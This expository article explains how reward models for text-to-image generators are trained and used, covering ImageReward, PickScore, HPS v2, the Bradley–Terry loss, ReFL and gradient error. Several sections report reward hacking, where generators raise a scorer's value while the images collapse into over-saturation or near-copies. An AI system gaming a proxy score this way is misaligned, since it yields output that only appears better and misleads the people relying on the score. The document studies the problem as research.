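# Training differentiable scorers for image generators from human or vision-language judgments

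## What a surrogate scorer is and why its gradient matters

A surrogate scorer is a neural network that takes a text prompt and an image and returns one number, an estimate of how highly a judge would rate that image for that prompt. The judge may be a group of paid annotators, the users of an image service, or a vision-language model (VLM), a language model that accepts images as input and answers in text. Most papers call the scorer a reward model. Developers use scorers late in training, after the image generator has learned from a huge, loosely filtered collection of captioned pictures. The aim is to move the generator's output towards images that people like and that match the prompt.

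McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*, list more beautiful images, nicer composition and more expressive lighting as typical goals of post-training, and note that this "true reward" cannot be written as a loss function. People can still judge which of two pictures better meets such goals, but a training run needs a great many judgments, and each one carries little information about what to change.

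### What a verdict costs

In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight participants took about 10 seconds to rate how well a caption fits an image. The same paper cites figures for judging art, where a direct rating took 27 seconds and a comparison took 10. Detailed annotation is slower. The 22 annotators of *ImagenWorld* (2026), a test of image generators, spent 30 to 90 seconds on each annotation. *DynT2I-Eval* (2026) paid people roughly $10 an hour to choose between two images.

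At that wage, a 10-second comparison costs just under 3 cents. McAllister and colleagues generate 432 pairs of images in each round of training, for up to 1,000 rounds. Having people judge all 432,000 pairs would take 1,200 hours and cost about $12,000 for a single run, and the computers would sit idle in every round until the annotators finished.

A VLM can replace the annotators, but its better verdicts are also expensive. *Z-Reward* (Jin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model uses about 750 output tokens (word fragments) per verdict when it reasons before scoring, and one token when it scores directly. *RubricRL* (2025), which uses OpenAI's o4-mini as the judge, reports a cost of about $1,180 per training epoch. The paper calls distilling the judge into a cheaper model promising, but adds that smaller models struggle to grade against varied, abstract criteria.

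Neither a pairwise preference nor a written score shows how to change an image to improve it. "B is better" is one bit of information about two images that may differ everywhere. A written score is also rounded. In an example from Jin and colleagues, a VLM with internal estimates of 3.8 and 4.2 may write "4" for both. A small change to the image therefore usually doesn't change the written score, so the score's derivative is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps.

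A scorer with a continuous output has a derivative with respect to every value in the image, and together these derivatives form the reward gradient. For a 512 by 512 colour image, the gradient contains 786,432 derivatives, and one backward pass through the network computes them all.

### Generators, latents and backbones

The generator in nearly all of this work is a diffusion model or a closely related flow model. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) explains that training corrupts real images with noise, and the network learns to undo the corruption. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network often 40 or 50 times, removing a little noise at each step in a way that fits the prompt. A flow model does much the same with a learned velocity, the direction in which a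 noisy image should move at each moment.

Many generators, including Stable Diffusion, work in a compressed representation of the image called the latent. A separate decoder turns the finished latent into pixels. If a scorer takes pixels as input, its gradient has to pass back through the decoder and then through one or more denoising steps to reach the generator's weights.

Most teams build a scorer from a backbone, a network already trained on images and text, and add a small output layer that produces the score. CLIP, the backbone of several early scorers, has separate image and text encoders whose outputs lie close together when a caption fits an image. BLIP can also process the text with the image's features as additional input, so the two interact before the score is computed. VLM backbones are far larger and encode more knowledge of objects, positions and counts. HPSv3, the latest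 in the Human Preference Score series, starts from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a VLM with about 7 billion parameters.

### The chain of stand-ins

The judge's verdicts are a proxy for what people want, the scorer approximates those verdicts, and the generator learns from the scorer alone. Each of these steps can introduce errors.

Judgment error is the gap between what people want and what the judge reports. Part of it comes from the judge's instructions. In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) instructed annotators to usually rank fidelity (correct shapes, no extra legs) and harmlessness above agreement with the prompt. The rule is defensible, but a user who asked for a horse would probably rank a flawless image of a dog lower than an annotator following the rule would. A scorer trained on these rankings learns the rule along with the annotators' taste.

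Imitation error is the gap between the judge's verdicts and the scorer's numbers. Some of it is unavoidable because the scorer has less information than the judge. Jin and colleagues' annotators consult a rubric with four qualities, five score levels and at least 15 example pictures for each level of each quality, which would take up roughly 307,200 image tokens in a model's input. They also adjust their scores by comparing images side by side, whereas the finished scorer receives one image and one prompt. Imitation error also comes from shortcuts. The two images in a preference pair tend to differ in style, flaws and content at once. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* that a scorer can therefore agree with people fairly often by favouring the prettier picture, without checking whether the objects in the prompt are there.

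Exploitation error, usually called reward hacking, arises when the generator learns to raise the score while the quality that the judge would report stays flat or falls. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes training against HPSv2, an earlier member of the Human Preference Score series, in which the score kept rising even as the images collapsed into severe over-saturation at around step 160. Qualities that the score doesn't measure can also get worse. McAllister and colleagues give the example of a reward for legible lettering, which may cause the rest of the picture to deteriorate.

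Reward hacking shows up only when the judge itself rates the generated images, and even this check misses the judge's own mistakes. If a VLM judge and its scorer both rate garish colours highly, they will agree throughout training, even if people dislike the result. Imitation error can also enter twice, as in Z-Reward, which trains a large VLM on human scores and then a smaller VLM on the large one's scores.

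### The Bradley–Terry loss

Judges often compare images, while a scorer has to give each image a number of its own. The standard bridge between the two is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r(a, c) for the score of image a under prompt c, and suppose that the judge preferred a to b. Then

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a, c) − r(b, c)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

loss = −ln P(a preferred to b)

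and training adjusts the scorer to make the average loss over all pairs as small as possible.

If the scorer gives the preferred image 1.2 and the other 0.4, the difference is 0.8, the predicted probability of the judge's choice is 0.69, and the loss is 0.37. Had the judge chosen the other image, the predicted probability of that choice would have been 0.31 and the loss 1.17. Confident mistakes raise the loss much more than confident correct predictions lower it.

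The margin between two images' scores reflects how reliably people choose one image over the other, not how much better that image is. If 69 of 100 judges prefer a, the average loss is lowest at a margin of about 0.8. If every judge agrees that a is better, even if the improvement is slight, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, reaching 0.007 at a margin of 5, so training pushes the margin up without limit. This is why Jin and colleagues reject the Bradley–Terry loss, which can drive apart the scores of two images that should both be near 4 on their scale.

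The loss also leaves one thing undetermined. Add to every score a constant k(c) that depends only on the prompt:

[r(a, c) + k(c)] − [r(b, c) + k(c)] = r(a, c) − r(b, c)

Adding an offset k(c) that depends only on the prompt leaves the score difference between two images for that prompt unchanged, and so leaves the loss unchanged. If a bicycle image scores 1.2 and a cathedral image scores 0.9 on different prompts, this is therefore no evidence that the bicycle is the better picture. The offset does not affect the reward gradient, because its derivative with respect to the image is zero.

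Su and colleagues train on additional pairs that keep the image fixed and vary the prompt, so the constants do not cancel and the data begin to constrain them. They also use same-image pairs to test visual understanding, but those results need some caution. A scorer trained only on ordinary pairs might fail the test because its constants are arbitrary, even if it captures the content of the image well enough.

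Scorers are usually evaluated by preference accuracy, the share of held-out image pairs on which the scorer gives the higher score to the image the judge preferred. Random guessing gets 50%. On the ImageReward test pairs, Su and colleagues measured 57.1% for plain CLIP. In the same test, four scorers trained on human preferences did better, with 61.6% for PickScore, 65.1% for ImageReward, 65.7% for HPSv2 and 66.8% for HPSv3.

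These numbers are better than they look, because people often disagree with each other too. Xu and colleagues found that two of their annotators chose the same image in 65.3% of cases on average, and two researchers in 71.2%. Accuracy also depends heavily on the mix of pairs, so comparing it across test sets is nearly meaningless. On Jin and colleagues' test set, the same scorer reaches 88.6% on all pairs without a tie, and 98.0% on pairs whose human scores differ by more than half a point.

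### Three uses of a scorer

The simplest way to use a scorer is to generate n images for a prompt and keep the one with the highest score. Xu and colleagues tried this with up to 64 candidates. Only the order of the scores matters, and the generator doesn't change, which limits the damage a bad scorer can do. It can pick the wrong image, but every candidate is still an ordinary output of the original generator. The drawback is that the generator has to make n images for every one the user sees.

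Policy-gradient training updates the generator using only score values. In the common group-based form, the program generates several images for one prompt, adding fresh random noise at each denoising step. It scores the images, then subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then updates the generator to make the random steps that led to above-average images more likely and the others less likely, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the original model. Because the method never differentiates the score, the scores could come from any source, including people.

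The individual updates in this scheme are noisy. McAllister and colleagues roughly estimate that close to half of them may work against the reward, and progress comes from their average. Dividing by the standard deviation can also exaggerate tiny differences between scores. For example, if two images score 0.300 and 0.301, their normalized scores are −1 and +1. *Pref-GRPO* attributes reward hacking to this exaggeration.

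To train the generator by backpropagation, the program uses the chain rule to multiply the derivative of the reward with respect to the image by the derivative of the image with respect to the generator's weights. It then changes the weights in the direction that raises the reward. ReFL sends the gradient through a single late denoising step, and DRaFT sends it through the last few steps or all of them. When the original reward has no gradient, LaSRO trains a differentiable substitute.

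Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, argue that policy-gradient training discards useful information when a gradient is available. Their method, DRaFT, improved a score for aesthetic quality more than 200 times faster than a policy-gradient method did. However, DRaFT did not prevent reward hacking. The images improved at first but eventually collapsed into near-copies of one high-scoring picture.

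Computing gradients also takes a lot of memory. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, lists 5.9 gigabytes for running HPSv2 or PickScore forward on a single video sample and more than 90 gigabytes for the backward pass. Ding reduces this with another surrogate, a network of 763,009 parameters that bypasses the decoder by reading latents directly and needs about 26 megabytes for the backward pass. This surrogate works even if the original scorer is not differentiable.

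### Why good values can come with a bad gradient

Preference accuracy tests values, and backpropagation never uses them. A one-dimensional case shows how far the two can come apart. Let an "image" be a number x between 0 and 1, let its true quality be x itself, and let the scorer return

x + 0.01·sin(1000x)

The scorer's value is always within 0.01 of the true value. It correctly orders any two images whose true scores differ by more than 0.02, so its preference accuracy on randomly drawn pairs is at least 96%. But its slope is 1 + 10·cos(1000x), which swings between −9 and 11, while the true slope is 1 everywhere. The scorer's slope has the wrong sign at about 47% of points, where a generator that followed it would make the image worse.

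A cruder method works better here. It takes two images 0.1 apart and divides the difference in score by the difference in x. The ripple can shift the result by at most 0.02/0.1 = 0.2, so the estimate lies between 0.8 and 1.2. McAllister and colleagues do something similar with real images. They generate two nearby variants and weight the difference between the pictures by the difference in reward, which gives an approximate gradient from reward values alone. *DiffusionRVGE* (2026) also approximates the gradient, by regressing reward differences on image differences. A direction can therefore be found without the scorer's exact gradient, and is sometimes better than the one that gradient gives.

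The general case takes a few lines. Let e be the scorer's value minus the true quality, and let J be the matrix of derivatives of the image with respect to the generator's weights. The update that the scorer recommends is the average of Jᵀ∇r, and the correct update is the same expression with the true quality in place of r. Subtracting one from the other leaves the average of Jᵀ∇e. If the size of J never exceeds some number L, then

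error in the update ≤ L × average size of ∇e

The value error e does not appear in the bound at all, only its slope does. (The argument assumes that "true quality" varies smoothly with the image, which seems a reasonable idealisation for the average opinion of many people, less so for one person's yes or no.)

This bound has a precedent in control theory. D'Oro and Jaśkowski (2020), in *How to Learn a Useful Critic?*, studied systems in which an actor network chooses actions and improves by following the gradient of a critic network, which predicts future reward. The actor corresponds to the generator and the critic to the scorer. They proved the same inequality with an extra factor for rewards that arrive later, and concluded that training should reduce the critic's gradient error directly. Debes and Tuytelaars (2026), in *Distributional Value Gradients for Stochastic Environments*, extended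 the result to random rewards. They also describe the natural remedy, Sobolev training, which adds the squared error of the gradient to the squared error of the value. Both terms seem to be necessary in practice, since training got stuck in degenerate solutions when D'Oro and Jaśkowski minimised the gradient error alone.

Sobolev training needs a correct gradient to match, and human judgments of images do not provide one. A scorer trained on human choices therefore gets whatever gradient its backbone and training produce. If the judge is a differentiable network, its gradient could in principle serve as the target.

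The ripple above was chosen to be a bad case. The bound permits bad gradients without predicting them, so how bad they are in real scorers has to be measured. Jin and colleagues followed their scorer's gradient and then went back to human annotators, who compared the results with the original generator's images on 400 prompts. The share of "better" verdicts exceeded the share of "worse" verdicts by 41.3 percentage points, so the gradient must have pointed in a useful direction much of the time.

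The gradient's usefulness also depends on the denoising step. Scorers learn from finished images, and Sabour, Albergo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Test-time Scaling of Diffusions with Flow Maps* that the gradient gives no clear signal on the noisy images of the early steps. They therefore predict the finished image first and score the prediction.

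## ImageReward: expert rankings turned into a scorer and a training signal

Both the overall approach and the practice of scoring a predicted finished image go back to ImageReward, which Xu and colleagues released in 2023. Other groups were training scorers on human choices at about the same time, but Xu and colleagues say they were the first to tune a diffusion model directly on a scorer's feedback. Their training method, Reward Feedback Learning (ReFL), is still in use. For example, *CRAFT* (2026) adapts it to teach a generator to reproduce particular subjects from reference pictures.

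### From prompts to pairs

The prompts come from DiffusionDB, a public collection of 1.8 million prompts from Stable Diffusion users, with the resulting images. To get a varied sample, Xu and colleagues converted each prompt into a vector, linked it to its 150 nearest neighbours, and favoured prompts whose neighbours they had not yet picked. This gave them 10,000 prompts with 4 to 9 images each.

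The annotators worked for a professional annotation company and had to pass a test of how well they agreed with the researchers. For each prompt, an annotator first chose a category and flagged unclear or harmful wording. They then rated every image from 1 to 7 for alignment (whether it shows what the prompt asks for), fidelity (whether the objects look right) and overall quality. They judged harmlessness by ticking boxes for problems such as violent or sexual content. Finally, they sorted the images into five slots from best to worst. A slot could hold two tied images, and the software rejected any ranking that contradicted the ratings.

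Under the guide, annotators were supposed to favor fidelity over alignment, except when an image matched the prompt clearly better and had only slight flaws. They had to decide for themselves what counted as slight.

Language was probably another source of judgment error. According to the guide, the prompts came with Chinese machine translations, and annotators were to look up unfamiliar words and artists in a search engine, or rate the image as a whole if the unknown words didn't seem to matter. But style words make up a large part of many DiffusionDB prompts. In *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) found the name of one illustrator, Greg Rutkowski, in about 15% of the dataset's prompts. An annotator who has never seen his paintings can't easily tell whether an image matches his style.

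After two months, Xu and colleagues had valid rankings for 8,878 prompts. A ranking of k images gives up to k(k − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 for four images and 36 for nine. Tied images don't count as a pair. Nine images sorted into five slots that hold at most two each must include four ties, which leaves 32 pairs. In total, the rankings gave 136,892 pairs, about 15 per prompt.

Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons, but the resulting pairs are not independent. If an annotator ranks image A above B and B above C, the preference for A over C follows. A single annotator also ranked all the images for a given prompt, so one person's quirks can affect every pair from that prompt, although an inspector checked the work.

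### Building the scorer

ImageReward uses BLIP as its backbone. Cross-attention layers in BLIP's text encoder combine each word of the prompt with the image features most relevant to it. A small output network then turns the combined features into a single number, and training minimises the Bradley–Terry loss over the pairs.

The main difficulty was that the scorer quickly overfitted the training pairs and did worse on new ones. Xu and colleagues got the best results by freezing 70% of the backbone's transformer layers, which means keeping their pretrained weights fixed. Frozen layers can't memorise the rankings, and they keep what BLIP learned from a much larger set of captioned images. The scorer was also sensitive to the learning rate and batch size, so they searched over those settings too.

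They then compared backbones and amounts of data. The table gives preference accuracy in percent for different numbers of training prompts.

| Backbone | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | – | – | 61.87 | 62.98 |
| BLIP | 63.07 | 63.18 | 64.71 | 65.14 |

BLIP trained on 1,000 prompts does slightly better than CLIP trained on 8,000. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because BLIP's text encoder has access to the image and because BLIP had a better pretraining set, but the experiment can't separate the two effects.

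The case for more data is weaker than ImageReward suggests. Doubling the prompts from 4,000 to 8,000 raises BLIP's accuracy by 0.43 points, but each accuracy has a standard error of at least 0.6 points on a test of 6,399 pairs.

### What an accuracy of 65% means

The test pairs come from 466 prompts that were not used in training. Xu and colleagues chose pairs labeled by annotators who agreed more closely with the researchers, so the labels are probably cleaner than average. On these pairs, ImageReward's accuracy was 65.1%, compared with 54.8% for CLIP and 57.4% for an aesthetic predictor, which rates the look of an image without using the prompt.

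Xu and colleagues say on their code page that ImageReward outperforms CLIP by 38.6%. This figure seems to come from another experiment, in which each scorer selected its top three images from up to 64 candidates and people ranked the selections. ImageReward's selections beat CLIP's 69.3% of the time, and 69.3 is 38.6% more than 50.

ImageReward's accuracy almost equals the 65.3% agreement between two annotators. It is tempting to conclude that ImageReward is as good as a scorer can get, but agreement between two people is not a ceiling on accuracy. Suppose that a share p of people prefer the more popular image in a pair. A perfect scorer would always choose that image and so match a random person with probability p. Two random people agree with probability

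p² + (1 − p)²

which is lower than p whenever p is between one half and 1. If every pair had the same p, an agreement of 65.3% would imply a p of about 0.78, and a perfect scorer would reach 78%. At the other extreme, people might be unanimous on 31% of pairs and split evenly on the rest. Agreement would again be 65.3%, but now even a perfect scorer would get only 65.3%. The true ceiling lies somewhere between these values, assuming that the annotators judge independently and that the test pairs are about as contentious as the 778 pairs used to measure agreement.

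Later scorers give some idea of where the ceiling lies. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) trained a much larger backbone on 1.5 million pairs and reached 66.8% on ImageReward's test set. The best scorer in its comparison, MPS, reached 67.5%, only 2.4 points above ImageReward after two years of work, which suggests a ceiling nearer the low end. However, these scorers learned from different annotators with different instructions, so they may predict those people's taste better without better predicting the taste of Xu and colleagues' annotators.

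ImageReward is much more accurate when the question has a clear answer. In *DPOK*, Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023) asked people whether images fitted simple prompts, then paired the good images with the bad ones. ImageReward scored the good image higher in 86% of pairs for colour, 80% for location, 80% for combinations of objects and 74% for counting. Much of its error on the original test therefore probably reflects disagreement among people. Disagreement doesn't explain the counting errors, though, since people rarely disagree about whether a picture shows four wolves.

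ImageReward also does worse on images unlike its training data. Ma and colleagues measured its accuracy at 58.6% on their test set, which includes real photographs and images from newer generators. They had 9 to 19 people judge each pair and set a 90% agreement threshold, so human disagreement can't explain much of the shortfall.

Errors on single pairs matter less when the scores are averaged, because random errors mostly cancel, although systematic errors don't. Xu and colleagues compared six generators using 1,000 images from each, and ranking them by average ImageReward score produced the same order as the human judges' ranking.

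### ReFL step by step

ReFL changes the generator's weights so that a single attempt is more likely to score well, which avoids generating dozens of candidates for every image. In the original experiments the generator was Stable Diffusion v1.4 with 40 denoising steps. One round of training goes as follows:

1. Take a real image with its caption, add noise, and update the generator with the ordinary pretraining loss, which penalises errors in predicting the noise.
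2. Take a prompt, start from pure noise, and denoise without tracking gradients until a randomly chosen point in the last ten steps.
3. Run the network once with gradient tracking on, and use its output to predict the finished latent in one jump.
4. Decode the prediction into pixels and score it with ImageReward.
5. Backpropagate from the score through the scorer, the decoder and that single run of the generator, then update the weights.

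The jump in the third step works because a noisy latent is a weighted sum of the clean latent and the noise. If α and σ are the two weights, x is the noisy latent and ε(x) is the network's estimate of the noise, the predicted clean latent is

x̂ = (x − σ·ε(x)) / α

*FewStepRL* (2026) writes the loss as −λR, where R is the score of the decoded prediction and λ sets its weight. (Xu and colleagues print it as λ·ReLU(R), which seems to lack a minus sign, since minimising it would lower the score.) The gradient with respect to the generator's weights is then

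−λ·Jᵀ∇R

where ∇R is the reward gradient carried back through the decoder to x̂, and J is the derivative of x̂ with respect to the weights. The earlier denoising steps also depend on the weights, but ReFL treats their output x as fixed. This saves a great deal of memory, because the computer only has to store the intermediate results of one step. It also means that the gradient contains no information about how the earlier steps should have gone.

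The pretraining loss pulls the generator towards real images. Xu and colleagues added it and gave the reward a weight of only 0.001 because the generator otherwise overfitted rapidly.

### Why only the last ten steps

To find out when the scores become useful, Xu and colleagues generated images from different starting noise, predicted the finished image at each of the 40 steps, and scored the predictions. Up to step 15, all the scores were low, whether the final image was good or bad. Between steps 15 and 30, the better images began to score higher, and from step 30 on, the scores generally distinguished good images from bad ones.

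Early predictions are poor for two reasons. A very noisy latent is compatible with many different pictures, and a network trained to minimise squared error predicts something like their average, which is blurry. The formula for x̂ also multiplies any error in the noise estimate by σ/α. In a standard diffusion model α² + σ² = 1, so this factor is about 10 when α is 0.1, but only 0.5 when α is 0.9. ImageReward was also not trained to judge which blurry predictions will become good images.

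Xu and colleagues also tried using only the last step, but training was very unstable and the results were bad. This may be specific to their set-up, because *CRAFT* describes single-step methods as generally having good stability, including a version of DRaFT that differentiates only one step.

Restricting training to late steps limits what the reward can teach. Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, note that the early steps set the broad structure of an image, while the later ones refine details such as texture and colour. The gradient from a late step can easily make a picture brighter or smoother, but it can't do much about a missing object. (The same network handles every step, so ReFL does change the early steps too, just without any direct feedback on them.)

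Shen and colleagues tested the effect of timing by using their own method to train a generator on PickScore over the noisiest quarter of the denoising process, the least noisy quarter, or all of it. For each of 200 prompts, annotators marked the worst image if any were over-saturated, too smooth or short of detail. Training on the least noisy quarter alone led to significantly more of these faults.

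The restriction comes from the scorer's training data, so a different scorer can remove it. In *Video Generation Models Are Good Latent Reward Models*, Mi, Yu and colleagues (2025) built such a scorer from the first eight blocks of a video generator, which was already trained to process noisy latents. While training the scorer, they added random amounts of noise to each video's latent but kept the human label for the finished video. The scorer was 85.5% accurate on motion quality, against 78.8% for a VLM-based scorer whose output fluctuated widely across noise levels. With the new scorer, a version of ReFL can use any denoising step and doesn't need the decoder. Training was at least 1.4 times faster than with a scorer that takes pixels.

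### What people thought of the images

Xu and colleagues compared ReFL with three other ways of using ImageReward to improve the same generator. Dataset filtering trains on the highest-scoring generated images and on the lowest-scoring ones with "Weird image" added to their prompts. Reward weighting gives high-scoring images more influence in training. RAFT generates ten images per prompt, trains on the best, and can repeat the cycle with the new generator. People ranked the resulting images for 466 real user prompts and 90 prompts designed to be difficult. The table shows how often, in percent, each method beat the original generator.

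| Method | User prompts | Difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ReFL | 58.8 | 58.5 |
| Dataset filtering | 55.2 | 51.7 |
| RAFT, one round | 49.9 | 42.3 |
| Reward weighting | 39.5 | 43.3 |
| RAFT, three rounds | 21.0 | 26.2 |

ReFL did best, but in direct comparison it beat dataset filtering only 52% of the time. RAFT got much worse with each round, which Xu and colleagues attribute to overfitting. RAFT never uses the reward gradient, so avoiding the gradient doesn't guarantee good results.

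A separate evaluation compared ReFL with using the scorer to pick the best of 64 images from the unchanged generator. On the user prompts, ReFL raised the average ImageReward score from 0.11 to 0.61, while selection raised it to 1.34 (scores have a standard deviation of about 1). People preferred the ReFL images to the originals 58.4% of the time and the selected images to the originals 73.3% of the time. By either measure, ReFL achieved roughly 40% of the improvement that selection did, but with only one image per prompt.

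ImageReward can also improve a generator through its scores alone. Fan and colleagues used policy-gradient training, with a penalty for drifting away from the original model, and raised the average score on 104 image captions from 0.22 to 0.55. They also trained on the prompt "Four roses", for which Stable Diffusion tended to produce pictures related to a whiskey of that name. ImageReward gave those pictures low scores, and after training the generator produced flowers. In this case the scores reflected a sensible human judgment that the generator's original output did not. When they left out the penalty in a test on another prompt, some images were over-saturated and had unnatural shapes.

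*Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025) argues that following the reward gradient carries a higher risk of reward hacking than using reward values alone. Shen and colleagues saw this happen when they applied ReFL to FLUX.1-dev, a much stronger generator than Stable Diffusion v1.4, with HPSv2.1 as the scorer. The HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.289 to 0.298, and the ImageReward score, which was not used in training, rose from 1.115 to 1.195. But when trained annotators rated images for 500 prompts, the share they called excellent fell from 5.3% to 3.1% overall and from 8.2% to 5.5% for realism.

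Shen and colleagues used their own implementation of ReFL and were promoting a competing method, so this may not be the best ReFL can do on FLUX. Still, the result is a reason to be wary of using one scorer to check another. Both scorers were trained mainly on images from older generators and could easily make the same mistakes on images from a better one.

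## PickScore and HPS v2: one architecture, two groups of people

Two scorers can also make the same mistakes because they are almost the same network. PickScore and HPS v2 both appeared in 2023, and both fine-tune CLIP ViT-H, a large version of CLIP, for 4,000 steps with nearly the same loss. The main difference is whose choices they learned from, so comparing them is fairly close to an experiment that changes only the judges. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, trained PickScore on choices by people who had written the prompts themselves, while Wu and colleagues trained HPS v2 on choices by paid contractors.

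### The shared formula

CLIP's text encoder turns the prompt x into a vector, and its image encoder turns the image y into another. The score is the inner product of the two vectors times a temperature T, a single learned number that sets the scale:

s(x, y) = T · ⟨E_txt(x), E_img(y)⟩

For two images of the same prompt, a softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the loss is the KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between the label p and the prediction q:

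q₁ = exp s(x, y₁) / [exp s(x, y₁) + exp s(x, y₂)]

loss = p₁ ln(p₁/q₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/q₂)

If the judge chose the first image, the label is (1, 0) and the loss reduces to −ln q₁. Since q₁ equals σ(s(x, y₁) − s(x, y₂)), this is the Bradley–Terry loss.

PickScore's training data also contain ties, which get the label (0.5, 0.5). If d is the difference between the two scores, the loss for a tie is ln cosh(d/2), which is zero when the scores are equal and grows as they move apart in either direction. Ties therefore limit margins that would otherwise grow without bound. Suppose four in five users choose image a and the fifth calls a tie. The average label is then (0.9, 0.1), and the loss is lowest at a margin of ln 9, or about 2.2. Without the tie, no finite margin would minimize the loss.

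PickScore and HPS v2 values are usually reported on different scales because of the temperature, T, which is about 100. CLIP's vectors have length 1, so their inner product is at most 1. PickScore values are usually multiplied by T and come out around 22, while HPS v2 values usually aren't and come out around 0.28. When Shen and colleagues trained FLUX against HPSv2.1, its score rose from 0.289 to 0.298. Multiplied by T, that rise is a margin of about 0.9, which corresponds to a prediction that people would choose the new image about 71% of the time.

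Training takes little compute. Both teams used batches of 128 pairs, so 4,000 steps cover 512,000 pairs, which is less than one pass over either dataset. Kirstain and colleagues needed less than an hour on eight A100 GPUs. The recipes differ in some details. Wu and colleagues trained only the last 20 layers of the image encoder and the last 11 of the text encoder, while Kirstain and colleagues gave less weight to pairs whose prompts had more pairs.

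Kirstain and colleagues also tried a loss closer to CLIP's original training loss. It treats every other image in the batch as a wrong answer to the prompt, so the scorer must also learn to match images with prompts. Accuracy fell from 70.5% to 65.2%, seemingly because this task competes with learning which of two images people prefer.

### Users and contractors

Pick-a-Pic is a web app. A user types a prompt, gets two images, and either picks one or declares a tie. The app then replaces the rejected image with a new one, and the process repeats until the user changes the prompt. In a pilot, Kirstain and colleagues also tried showing two or four images without allowing ties, but two images with ties gave the best engagement and the best agreement between people.

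Pick-a-Pic recruited users through social media and banned those who ran several copies of the app at once, made choices implausibly fast or generated sexual content. Its training set has 583,747 choices by 4,375 users, an average of about 133 each, on 37,523 prompts. Since a winning image stays on the screen until it loses, one good image can appear in many of a prompt's pairs, which average about 16.

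The images came from several versions of Stable Diffusion at different guidance scales. The guidance scale sets how strongly the generator pushes an image towards the prompt, and high values tend to give more vivid pictures. Users usually preferred images made at a scale of 9 to images made at 3. A scorer that learns this preference may keep rewarding vividness past the point where people still like it. Ma and colleagues repeatedly picked the best image in a batch, added noise to it and generated a new batch from the result. When they used PickScore to choose the image, the results ended up with excessively saturated colours.

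HPS v2's predecessor, HPS v1, also learned from users. For *Human Preference Score* (2023), first released as *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference*, Wu, Sun and colleagues collected 25,205 choices by 2,659 people from a Discord channel where users generate images. They built HPS v1 on a smaller CLIP model than the one in HPS v2.

For HPS v2, the team switched to paid judges. Its dataset, HPD v2, has 798,090 choices by 57 contractors, about 14,000 each. The prompts come from DiffusionDB and from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. Wu and colleagues had ChatGPT clean up the prompts, partly to remove the artist names and other style words common in DiffusionDB. The cleaned prompts are easier for a stranger to judge but less like what people typed.

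### How an instruction becomes part of the objective

A contractor has no particular image in mind to judge the results against, so Wu and colleagues had to specify the criteria. Under their guidelines, a contractor should choose the better-looking image even if the other follows the prompt more closely.

To see what this does to a scorer, suppose that its score is

s = a · (looks) + b · (match with the prompt)

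and that contractors compare an image that is one point better on looks with another that is one point better on match. The rule says that the first image wins, so training has to make a larger than b. If the contractors apply the rule without exception, the loss keeps falling as the gap between a and b widens. Nothing in the loss distinguishes a rule that contractors followed from a taste that they hold. A generator trained on the scorer then faces the same exchange rate. With a = 3 and b = 1, it can lose two points of match to gain one point of looks and still come out ahead.

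The aesthetic predictor, which does not use the prompt, scores 76.8% on HPD v2. This is well above the 65.1% of plain CLIP, which measures only how well the image fits the prompt. On Pick-a-Pic, CLIP does better, scoring 60.8% to the aesthetic predictor's 56.8%.

The rule is probably not the whole explanation. HPD v2 compares images from very different generators, along with some real photographs, and large gaps in quality make appearance a good predictor of which image people prefer, whatever rule they follow. The dataset in *HPSv3++* (2026) compares only images that the same generator made for the same prompt, partly because pairs with large quality gaps may encourage reward hacking.

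### Each scorer on the other's test

The table gives preference accuracy in percent on the two test sets. The Pick-a-Pic figures come from Kirstain and colleagues, except for HPS v2, which Ma and colleagues tested later.

| | Pick-a-Pic | HPD v2 |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 70.5 | 79.8 |
| HPS v1 | 66.7 | 77.6 |
| HPS v2 | 63.8 | 83.3 |
| ImageReward | 61.1 | 74.0 |
| One person | 68.0 | 78.1 |

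Each scorer wins at home. PickScore leads HPS v2 by 6.7 points on the users' choices and trails it by 3.5 points on the contractors' choices. (Wu and colleagues chose some of their training settings on the HPD v2 test set itself, which probably flatters HPS v2 a little.)

More surprisingly, HPS v1 beats HPS v2 on Pick-a-Pic, even though it has a smaller backbone and was trained on about a thirtieth of the data. The most likely reason is that HPS v1 also learned from people who generate images for themselves. The two figures come from different papers, which may have handled ties differently, so the exact gap may not be reliable.

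Ma and colleagues trained the same CLIP ViT-H on the HPSv3 data, which has far more pairs than Pick-a-Pic, most of them labelled by paid annotators. The model reached 63.9% on Pick-a-Pic, almost the same as HPS v2, so more data from other people did not make up for the missing data from users.

On test sets other than their own, which scorer does better depends on who judged the images. HPS v2 beats PickScore by about 4 points on ImageReward's test set, where annotators also worked from written guidelines. On Ma and colleagues' more recent test set, the two are nearly equal, at 65.3% for HPS v2 and 65.6% for PickScore.

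Results on other recent tests vary a lot. *Omni-Reward* (2025) reports 69.6% for PickScore on its text-to-image pairs, excluding ties. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) reports 53.0% for ImageReward on MMRB2, a newer benchmark, which is barely better than guessing.

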